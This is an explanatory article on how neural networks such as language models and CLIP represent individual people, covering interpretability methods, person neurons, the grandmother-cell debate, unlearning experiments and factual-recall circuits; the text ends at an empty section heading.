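# How neural networks represent individual people

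## What it means for a network to represent a person

During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the network's outputs fit the training data. When the data are web pages and photographs, many of the examples concern particular people, and information about those people ends up in the weights. A language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and an image generator draws a recognisable politician from a name alone. Engineers don't enter this information by hand, and nobody can look it up in the weights by a person's name.

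Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has made some progress in locating information about individual people. The central question is whether a network stores what it has learned about one person separately from what it has learned about people in general, and whether anyone can change the first without affecting the second. This would help those who want a model to forget a private individual.

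### Four abilities

"The network represents Michael Jordan" can mean four things. It can mean that the network recognizes him, responding differently to his name or face than to an unfamiliar one. It can mean that the network recalls his attributes, such as his sport or birthplace. It can mean that the network distinguishes him from other people in the same text, so that it does not attribute someone else's age to him. Or it can mean that the network can reproduce his likeness.

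A network can have one of these without the others, such as recognition without any facts to recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one signal inside Google's Gemma 2 language models that switches on for "Michael Jordan" and another that switches on for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The signal for familiar names also switches on for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, so it can hardly encode any one person's birthplace. When the researchers turned that signal up while asking about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the model invented facts about him instead of declining to answer.

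Distinguishing people does not require stored knowledge about them either. A model can keep track of two invented characters in a story even though neither appears in its training data. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a model's early layers, mentions of different entities (people, places, companies and so on) already form groups that a flat boundary can separate almost cleanly. A model trained only on text may list every team Jordan played for but contain no information about his likeness from which anyone could draw his face.

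### One sentence, token by token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is six tokens: Michael, Jordan, plays, the, sport, of. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. The table's entry for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

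That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token's position. The model then applies a stack of layers, and every layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the stream at position *i* after layer *ℓ* as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

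where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of its feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). One model in their experiments, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 such layers.

An attention head copies information from one position to another. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at that position. Because a head never uses later positions, the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" can receive information from "Michael", but not the reverse.

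The MLP processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the other is what the neuron writes back to the stream when the pattern is present. To detect the pattern, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In a toy example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a total of 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative total from the same inputs. The activation function, which here turns negative totals into zero, keeps that neuron inactive.

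After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. If the earlier steps have worked, "basketball" gets one of the highest probabilities.

A network can't identify Michael Jordan's sport from either token of his name alone, because "Michael" also fits Michael Phelps, and "Jordan" also fits a country, a river and many other athletes. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studied 1,500 athletes in the language model Pythia 2.8B, describes the task as a Boolean AND of first name Michael and surname Jordan. In principle, a single neuron could compute this. Suppose it adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", then subtracts 1.5. Either token alone gives −0.5, which the activation function sets to zero, while both together give 0.5, so the neuron fires.

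Real networks don't have to do it that tidily, but they do have to combine the two tokens in one vector. Because attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, the earliest position where this can happen is "Jordan". Early MLP layers look up facts about the player there, and later attention heads carry the sport to the position of "of".

Michael Jordan's name is typical in spanning more than one token. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reports that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in the experiment into multiple tokens, with a median of three. GPT-2's vocabulary splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which is closely related to sprinting. Even a complete name may not identify one person. A well-known machine learning researcher at Berkeley is also called Michael Jordan, and his name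 has the same two tokens as the basketball player's.

### The research tools

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a property humans can name, such as "plays basketball". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a feature's activity should not only predict the property but also affect what the model does. Researchers turned to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting features share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class that as a hypothesis.

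A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is an extra network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, *b* is a constant, and almost all of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given input. An SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for, such as the signals for familiar and unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found. Finding a feature this way does not show that the model uses it. It is also not settled whether features are always better to study than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

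A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Given the activation vector at "Jordan", for example, it outputs "basketball". High accuracy on names outside the probe's training set shows that the activations contain this information.

The remaining tools intervene in the model's computation. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model is running, $x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$. If the output shifts as expected, the direction can influence behaviour, but this doesn't show how the model normally arrives at its answer. Ablation removes or reverses a component's activity. If the model can then no longer do something, that ability depended on the component. Geva and colleagues ablate connections instead of components, blocking attention from the last position to the name and measuring how much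 the probability of the right answer drops.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If copying the vector at "Jordan" into a run about a baseball player changes the answer to basketball, the vector carries the sport. Patching comes closer to testing whether a component is sufficient, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary.

Ablation and patching can both mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), another survey, notes that a feature the model uses can look dispensable under ablation because a redundant pathway takes over. It also describes a case in which patching changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive until the researchers intervened.

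Probes are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. It may detect something that merely correlates with the property. The information it finds may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer, or the probe may be so flexible that it finds patterns in noise.

Researchers trained probes to predict the year a historical figure died from the activations of the language model Llama-2, and took the result as evidence that the model holds something like a timeline. Barenholtz later ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers that record only which words tend to occur near each other, and no network processes the name. The probe still accounted for 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death, presumably because texts about people from the same era share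 a vocabulary.

Llama-2 did considerably better, mostly by placing people in the right century. Within a century, all the representations Barenholtz tested ordered people poorly.

Following a probe with an intervention can test whether the model uses what the probe found. A Google DeepMind team trained a probe to identify an athlete's sport from the vector at the last token of the name. The team then showed that patching only the part of the vector that the probe reads changed the model's answer, so it is fair to say that the model uses that information.

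### Person-specific and generic knowledge

Generic person knowledge is what a network has learned about people as a class, while person-specific knowledge is what it has stored about one named or depicted individual. A probe that predicts the century of a person's death correctly but gets the order of deaths within it wrong has mostly found generic knowledge, because a person shares a century with everyone else who lived in it, and the exact year of death is much more specific to the individual.

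In text, person-specific information includes facts such as Jordan having played basketball and having been born in Brooklyn. Generic information includes the facts that athletes have a sport, everybody has a birthplace, and nurses outnumber astronauts. In images, the person-specific information is whatever makes a picture look like Jordan rather than another tall man with a shaved head. The generic information includes where eyes sit in a face and how skin looks when lit from the side.

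It is hard to test whether a model knows about a particular person, because generic knowledge often produces the right answer. Google DeepMind's team faced this problem when selecting athletes from three sports. A blind guess would be right a third of the time, so a filter for correct answers would keep about 333 of every thousand athletes the model didn't know. The team therefore kept only athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport, which reduces the number of lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate them. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that this may not have excluded every guess.

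Wilson Brown is not a real player, so whatever the steered model produced about him must have come from generic knowledge or from details of other people. An image generator given an obscure person's name will likewise tend to draw a plausible face that belongs to someone else.

### Two hypotheses about storage

The separate-store hypothesis holds that a network has a separate, identifiable part for each individual it has learned about, like the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell for one particular person. Yona and colleagues looked for such parts among MLP neurons.

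On the shared-properties hypothesis, the network represents Jordan as a combination of properties he shares with other people (American, male, athlete, basketball, Chicago, the 1990s), each at a certain strength. In the notation of the SAE, the directions $d_j$ are the same for everyone, and only the list of strengths $a_j$ is specific to him.

The hypotheses lead to different expectations when somebody interferes with the network.

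| Intervention | Separate store | Shared properties |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the part most closely tied to one person | That person's facts disappear and other people's stay | Many people lose something, above all those who resemble the target |
| Editing one of the person's facts | The change stays with that person | The change leaks to similar people |
| Erasing the person | Clean removal is possible, and generic knowledge survives | Either traces remain from which the person can be pieced together, or knowledge of similar people goes too |

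The two are harder to tell apart in practice. A network might have a small dedicated trigger for Jordan, say one neuron, that only switches on the right combination of shared properties. Silencing it would wipe out Jordan's facts and nobody else's, just as if the facts were stored there. Yona and colleagues allow for this by using the term "access points" to what a model knows about an entity. Editing is a better test. If the trigger itself writes out "basketball", changing its output should change the sport. If it writes only an identity, which later layers expand into facts, the sport is stored elsewhere and an edit at the trigger will have trouble changing it.

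The result can also depend on what researchers ablate. Under superposition, Jordan could have his own direction, spread across thousands of neurons that also help represent other people. Ablating those neurons one at a time would suggest that the network represents him through shared properties, while ablating the direction would suggest a separate store. If an ablation fails to remove the information, that is only weak evidence against a separate store, because the network may contain a second copy.

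The answer may also differ from person to person. A network might have dedicated machinery for a basketball star who appears in millions of documents, but none for a retired dentist mentioned in three. The experiments focus heavily on well-known people. Yona and colleagues studied 200 popular countries, cities and people, and Google DeepMind used only athletes whose sport the model already gave correctly. The results may not apply to private individuals, who have the strongest reasons to want a model to forget them.

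## Neurons in CLIP that respond to famous people

Neuroscientists have recorded human brain cells that each seem to represent one person, including one that responded to pictures of Michael Jordan. Researchers later found similar units in CLIP, an image recognition system from OpenAI, and compared them to these brain cells. In both cases, the idea that one cell or unit represents one person is too simple.

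### Recordings from human patients

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy et al., 2005) studied eight epilepsy patients whose seizures could not be controlled with drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures started. This gave the researchers a rare chance to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

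Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those subjects. A neuron that had reacted only to a particular pose or background would not fire for views without it.

One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the rest of the 87 pictures. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman. It also fired for the words "Halle Berry" on the screen, which share no visual feature with the photographs that could explain the response.

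In a third recording, cells near one electrode responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name, and to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response apparently depended on which building the patient thought it was.

The team recorded 993 units, each either a single neuron or a few whose signals couldn't be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject. The researchers counted a unit as consistent if its firing separated pictures of the subject from all the others better than it separated any of 99 random groups of pictures from the rest. Of the 51 consistent units, 38 responded to people.

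Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name. Such units were more common in more recent recordings. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 86 of them among 314 units that responded to exactly one picture.

### The grandmother-cell debate

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a tall story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a Russian neurosurgeon deletes the concept of "mother" from a patient's brain by destroying all of the several thousand neurons that represent it, then moves on to the concept of "grandmother". This ablation experiment can only work if the brain stores each person separately.

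In the strictest version of the grandmother cell idea, one neuron represents one person and nothing else. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) conceded that a neuron that fires for Halle Berry's face and name could in principle be a grandmother cell, but gave several arguments against that reading. One is that there must be many such neurons for each person, because researchers would otherwise be very unlikely to find them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, and a session records from a hundred at most. If only one neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of recording from it would be about one in ten million.

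The claim that these neurons respond to nothing else is also doubtful. Eight of the 51 consistent units in the 2005 recordings responded to two different people or things. When the researchers tested the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

A patient sees only about ninety pictures in a session, out of the many thousands of things he or she could recognize. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked out what this implies. Let *a* be the fraction of all familiar things that a neuron responds to. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

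$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

which peaks at *s*/*S*. So a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred most likely responds to about 1% of everything the patient recognizes. For someone who recognizes ten thousand things, that is a hundred of them.

The team analyzed 1,425 units with a version of this calculation that also accounts for neurons that never responded. Using a strict threshold for what counts as a response, they estimated *a* at about 0.54%. At that value, roughly 5 million neurons would respond to each person or object, and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them. Waydo and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because many neurons near an electrode stay silent for a whole session and the patients mostly saw people and places they knew well.

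*An extension of the localist representation theory* still argues that grandmother cells are common in the brain. It cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the session. That is striking, but no session can rule out a response to something the patient never saw. One could also defend the idea by saying that the Aniston neuron represents "actresses in *Friends*", but then it would no longer represent just one person.

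How much information these cells carry about a person is also unclear. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that the cells tend to lack sensory detail, which the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has to supply. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, likewise contrast these neurons, now called concept cells, with the more distributed representations in the neocortex that support knowledge of facts. If they are right, a Halle Berry neuron may fire whenever she comes up, while most of what the patient knows about her is stored elsewhere in the brain.

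### How CLIP learns who is in a picture

OpenAI announced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, in early 2021. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. The training data are images from the web with their captions. Training moves the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption, and away from the other captions in the same batch. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, write the loss for image *i* as

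$$\ell(i) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(v_i, t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the image's embedding, $t_i$ is its caption's embedding, *N* is the number of pairs, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption. A second term does the same for matching captions to images.

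Suppose a batch contains a photograph of Donald Trump at a microphone and another of Ted Cruz at a microphone, with captions that differ only in the name. If the network recognizes only "politician giving a speech", it has to split its probability evenly between the two captions, so its loss on these images can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. If it learns to tell the two men apart, it can bring the loss close to zero. The names in the captions therefore train the network to recognize people, without anyone having to label the faces.

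*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about captions in general. Captioning a photograph from a stadium requires recognizing the sport and perhaps the players. Captioning a photograph of a politician or celebrity giving a speech is even harder, because a good caption depends on knowing who is speaking and what they usually talk about. Such photographs are also especially popular online.

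### Person neurons

Goh's team studied the image networks of four CLIP models, mainly the mid-sized RN50-x4. These are convolutional networks, in which each neuron detects one pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The team focused on the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons in RN50-x4.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers first looked at which images in a large dataset activated it most. They also used feature visualization, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. This tends to produce a jumble for a neuron that responds to both faces and logos, so they added a term that pushes the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces. Finally, they rendered English words as pictures and listed the ones that activated the neuron most. The neurons are in the image network, so they respond to a name as a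 picture of its letters.

The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen neurons and judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself, and the researchers could not yet interpret the remaining three. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 88%. The researchers who proposed the interpretations also decided which neurons counted as interpretable.

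Some of the neurons respond to particular people and characters. The Spider-Man neuron responds to the costumed hero, drawings of him, spiders, and the written word "spider". When OpenAI announced the discovery, it compared this neuron to the Halle Berry neuron. A Jesus neuron responds to paintings of him and his written name, but also to crosses and crowns of thorns. A Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols, historical documents and, more loosely, German food. The response to German food suggests that this neuron does more than recognize one man.

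There is some independent evidence that training on both images and text makes a network more like the hippocampus. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared various networks with brain scans and found that multimodal ones consistently explained hippocampal activity better than networks trained on one kind of input. The scans can't resolve single cells, though, so they show a similarity in overall patterns of activity and aren't evidence that the networks and the hippocampus have matching person neurons.

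### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues examined the Donald Trump neuron more closely than the other person neurons. They collected about 650 images that activated it at levels ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and sorted them by hand into categories. The labeller could not see how strongly each image had activated the neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Values that high would be practically impossible under a bell curve, but these activations have much thicker tails.

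The Trump neuron responds to Donald Trump's face, as well as to caricatures and effigies of him, "Make America Great Again" hats, and references to his border wall.

The 90% figure means that an image that activates the neuron very strongly almost certainly has to do with Trump, but it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump don't activate it. To help with that, the team ran a second experiment. They searched Google Images for "X giving a speech at a microphone" with the names of eleven people, removed photographs without a clear view of the face, and took each person's median activation. Because everyone was doing the same thing, differences between people are less likely to come from the setting. Trump's photographs activated the neuron most. Those of Mike Pence, his vice president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist, also activated it, but less strongly.

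Other images pushed the neuron's activation below zero, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The hand-labelled set contained only four images related to black and gay rights, so the researchers also measured the neuron's response to the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights". Most of these responses were roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Photographs of King and rainbow flags were consistently at −4 or lower, while an image of several teenagers raising their fists was at −2.5.

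These negative values are easy to overinterpret because they are measured before the activation function, which sets them to zero. Later layers therefore receive the same zero from this neuron for a photograph of King as for anything else that doesn't activate it.

Goh and colleagues describe the Trump neuron as a landscape of associations, "with the person themself as simply the tallest peak." They prefer to think of such neurons as the visual counterpart of a topic. This description fits the data better than calling the neuron a store of facts about Trump, and it also resembles the behavior of the human neuron that fired for both Aniston and Kudrow. Researchers can run millions of images through an artificial network to find a neuron's weaker associations, whereas a patient has time to view only about ninety.

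### People without a neuron of their own

The vast majority of people that CLIP recognizes don't have their own neuron. Goh and colleagues say that a combination of neurons represents them instead, often neurons for related things. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Mike Pence. The researchers did not find a neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that fires for her.

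CLIP models also differ in which people they have neurons for. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. How often a person appears in the training data seems to matter, as does how strongly people react to them. The data date from 2019, and the researchers guess that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron, but they did not train a model to check.

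The training method can also affect whether a network develops a neuron for a particular person. Several years before CLIP, *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) compared two networks that combined faces with names. The first used sparse coding, which keeps most units inactive at any moment, and one of its units fired for Halle Berry but not for other people or names. The second was more conventional, and none of the three units that responded most strongly to her combined face and name was this selective. The absence of a person neuron may therefore reflect how a network spreads information across its units as much as whom it can recognize.

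The layer that contains the Trump neuron also has many neurons that respond to general traits of people, such as gender, age or mustaches, and dozens that respond to emotions. About 4% of the layer's neurons respond to regions of the world, and the layer represents ethnicity mostly through these neurons. The team labelled more than 400 images for one neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names activated it most, while its medium-strength responses were mainly to people's ethnicity.

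CLIP combines neurons like these to represent things that have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues traced the connection from sentences such as "I feel jealous" back to the image network and found that jealousy is roughly the "success" neuron plus the "grumpy" neuron, and boredom is "relaxed" plus "grumpy". They also tested the neurons' causal effect by feeding CLIP a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron for an emotion, which increased the match with the corresponding word.

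The causal test was only for emotions. For the person neurons, the evidence shows what activates them, but the team did not silence the Trump neuron to find out whether CLIP could still recognize Trump. CLIP may represent Mike Pence as the same kind of sum, with some Trump, some politics and some older man, but the test on emotions doesn't establish this.

A concept without its own neuron isn't always a sum of neurons with obvious meanings. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell when one of their own photos came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighborhood. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies along a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated arrangement. Pence, who also has no neuron of his own, might have such a direction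 too.

### Newer image encoders

Many later CLIP models use a transformer for images too, and in these the case for single neurons representing individual people looks weaker. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows examples of neurons whose top images have little in common, alongside sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that correspond to cleaner attributes. One SAE feature, from a set of celebrity photographs, corresponds to blondeness. It might help the model recognize a particular blond celebrity, but it isn't specific to any one person. These few examples can't be compared directly with Goh's 76%, but they give little reason to expect a similar figure for transformers.

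One problem with SAE features is that most of those in the embedding space shared by CLIP's image and text networks respond only to images or only to text, according to a finding cited in *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't contradict Goh and colleagues, because the neurons they studied respond to *pictures* of words, which are still images.

Qin's team built sparsity into CLIP's training instead of using SAEs. Their model's embeddings have 55,296 dimensions, less than 1% of which are active for a typical input. It classifies images about as accurately as an ordinary CLIP model of the same design (75.6% against 75.1% on average across six benchmarks). Researchers could use a model like this to test whether people share neurons in ordinary CLIP only because there are too few neurons for each person to have one. If so, more people should have their own feature in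 the sparse model.

Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test on named people by trying to make transformer-based CLIP models forget one celebrity at a time. They gathered 1,000 to 6,000 captioned images for each celebrity and looked for a single layer where a change would strongly affect that person's images but barely affect a sample of others. They shifted that layer's weights in one direction until the model no longer matched the person's pictures to their name. For comparison, they ran gradient ascent, an older method that changes the whole model in many small steps.

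| Change to CLIP | Accuracy on the removed celebrity | Accuracy on celebrities (CelebA) | Accuracy on objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05% | 61.38% | 60.12% |
| One-layer edit | 0% | 58.32% | 59.96% |
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 0% | 53.86% | 60.03% |
| Gradient ascent, larger steps | 0% | 24.92% | 35.88% |

The one-layer edit comes close to a clean removal, as the separate-store hypothesis predicts. But the small amount of damage it does is mostly to the recognition of other people, which the shared-properties hypothesis predicts. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on celebrities and by less than 0.2 on objects. The test covered 100 celebrities, so even if the removed person was one of them, that person's own pictures would explain less than one point of the drop. Gradient ascent with small steps shows the same pattern more strongly, losing 7.5 points on celebrities and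 0.1 on objects.

Neither result shows where the model stored information about the person. A layer contains many neurons, so changing a whole layer doesn't isolate a single neuron like the Trump neuron. Also, accuracy here means matching a face to a name, which is the link Cai and colleagues trained the edit to break. A model that scores zero may still be able to tell the person's face from everyone else's.

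## How a language model recalls facts from a person's name

A language model that reads a person's name has to supply facts about them, whereas CLIP only has to match the name to a face. Researchers have traced how language models recall these facts layer by layer, mostly with prompts that a single token can complete, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, testing each on about 1,200 facts it already completed correctly. They describe three steps. Early layers gather information about the person at the last token of the name. Information from the question's wording then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers pick out the requested attribute and move it there.

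The researchers examined what the first step produces by converting the vector at the name's last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model normally does only after its last layer. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The researchers then measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the vectors of the name's separate tokens gave only about 4% in GPT-2, so most of the information comes from the layers, not the tokens themselves.

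A related word isn't always a fact about the person. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of the information the model gathers at his name seems to be about Southeast Asia in general.

For the last step, the researchers looked at what the attention heads in each layer add to the last position. They counted an extraction whenever this contribution, taken alone, ranked the model's answer first. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68% of the facts, compared with only 31% for the MLPs. They then intervened at each step.

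| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cancel the early MLPs' output at the name's last token, ten layers at a time | Share of related tokens falls by about 88% |
| Cancel the attention output there instead | Share falls by less than 30% |
| Stop the last position from reading the name, in middle and upper layers | Probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |
| Stop it from reading the rest of the prompt, in somewhat earlier layers | Probability falls by 35% to 45% |
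| Give later attention heads an early-layer version of the name's vectors | Extraction rate falls by up to 50% |

The last of these interventions shows that the third step depends on the first. If the heads could find the sport from the bare name, an early version of the vectors would work just as well. Before the heads extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so they also do more than pass on the person's most prominent association.

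The attention heads themselves may store some of the knowledge. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. The heads that most often did this contained hundreds of such links, so they can hardly be dedicated to one person each.

### The Michael Duncan problem

In its Fact Finding project, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked out in more detail how Pythia 2.8B carries out the first step for athletes. The attention heads in the model's first two layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. The next five MLP layers convert the combined tokens into a vector from which a simple classifier can read the sport. Much later in the model, a few attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team stripped the model down to these parts and read off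 the sport right after the five MLP layers, the sport was still correct for 85% of the athletes.

The lookup also works almost as well when the input is only the athlete's name, so it doesn't depend on a question about sports. The name itself triggers the model to retrieve the sport, which may help it predict later tokens.

For names of two tokens, what enters the five MLP layers is roughly a sum: one vector for the first name plus another for the surname. This causes a problem. Suppose the model scored each name for basketball by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. Then

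$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If a score above 1 means "plays basketball", and the two real players each score above 1, the left side is greater than 2. At least one name on the right must then also score above 1, and the model would invent a basketball player. Addition alone can't solve this, so the MLPs' activation functions have to do some of the work.

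Google DeepMind considered two ways the MLPs might recall facts about an athlete from a name. In the simpler one, single-step detokenisation, each neuron would detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and output the facts the model has stored about that player. Athletes would share these neurons to save space. The alternative, hash and lookup, has two stages. The first layers would scramble each name into a code that has almost nothing in common with the codes of other names, even those that share a token. Neurons in later layers would then respond to the codes of, say, all baseball players.

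In single-step detokenisation, the same neurons would supply all the facts about Jordan, whereas in hash and lookup, one neuron could supply basketball for every basketball player and another could supply Chicago for everyone who played there.

### What the tests showed

Single-step detokenisation failed three tests. In one, the team cut the connections between pairs of the five MLP layers, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from the first of the five. If each neuron worked directly from the name, the layers shouldn't have needed each other's output.

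The second test used nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The team ablated each neuron in the five layers individually and measured how much each fact depended on it. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, a neuron that mattered for one fact should also matter for the others. The correlations between facts were very low. Only the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympics were moderately correlated, perhaps because both are years. This is evidence against a small, separate set of neurons that stores all the facts about Jordan, although ablating single neurons could miss a store spread over many of them.

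The third test asked whether the neurons that pass the sport on to later heads combine the two tokens themselves. The team compared a neuron's activation *n* for the full name with its activation when one or both tokens are different:

$$n(\text{both}) - n(\text{first name only}) - n(\text{surname only}) + n(\text{neither})$$

A neuron that adds 1 for each token gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while one that fires only for the full name gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the excess over simple addition came from its own activation function, because earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

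The evidence for hash and lookup was somewhat stronger. If an MLP layer merely added up contributions from the two tokens, its outputs for the four names would obey the same equation as the scores for Michael Duncan and the others. In most of the five layers, the outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking that equation completely, so the first layers do scramble names to some extent.

The early layers apparently scramble names and look up facts at the same time. The MLP outputs were larger for known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same names, and a probe could predict the sport better after each successive layer, with no sudden jump from chance to high accuracy. Scrambling alone would treat every name alike and provide no information about sports.

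The team also found a neuron that fits the lookup stage. It activates more strongly for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information from earlier layers that the athlete plays baseball. But when the researchers removed the part of its input most closely tied to this information, it still activated more strongly for the baseball player 83% of the time. It also activates on unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". To the extent that the neuron represents baseball, it does so for many players, as the shared-properties hypothesis predicts.

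The researchers also tested whether the baseball neuron uses information unique to each athlete. They removed from each athlete's vector everything they could reconstruct from the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still did better than chance, at about 60% compared with 50%. The team later realized that this was weaker evidence of person-specific information than it first seemed, because some shared information about baseball could survive the removal in noisy vectors.

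The team considered its attempt to explain the five layers mostly a failure. This may be due to the task as much as the method. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help the model predict what George Brett played, so it has to memorize each athlete, and there may be no simpler rule to discover. The five layers also contain about 50,000 neurons, while the experiment covered only 1,500 athletes, so many different explanations could fit the data.

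### Adding up partial answers

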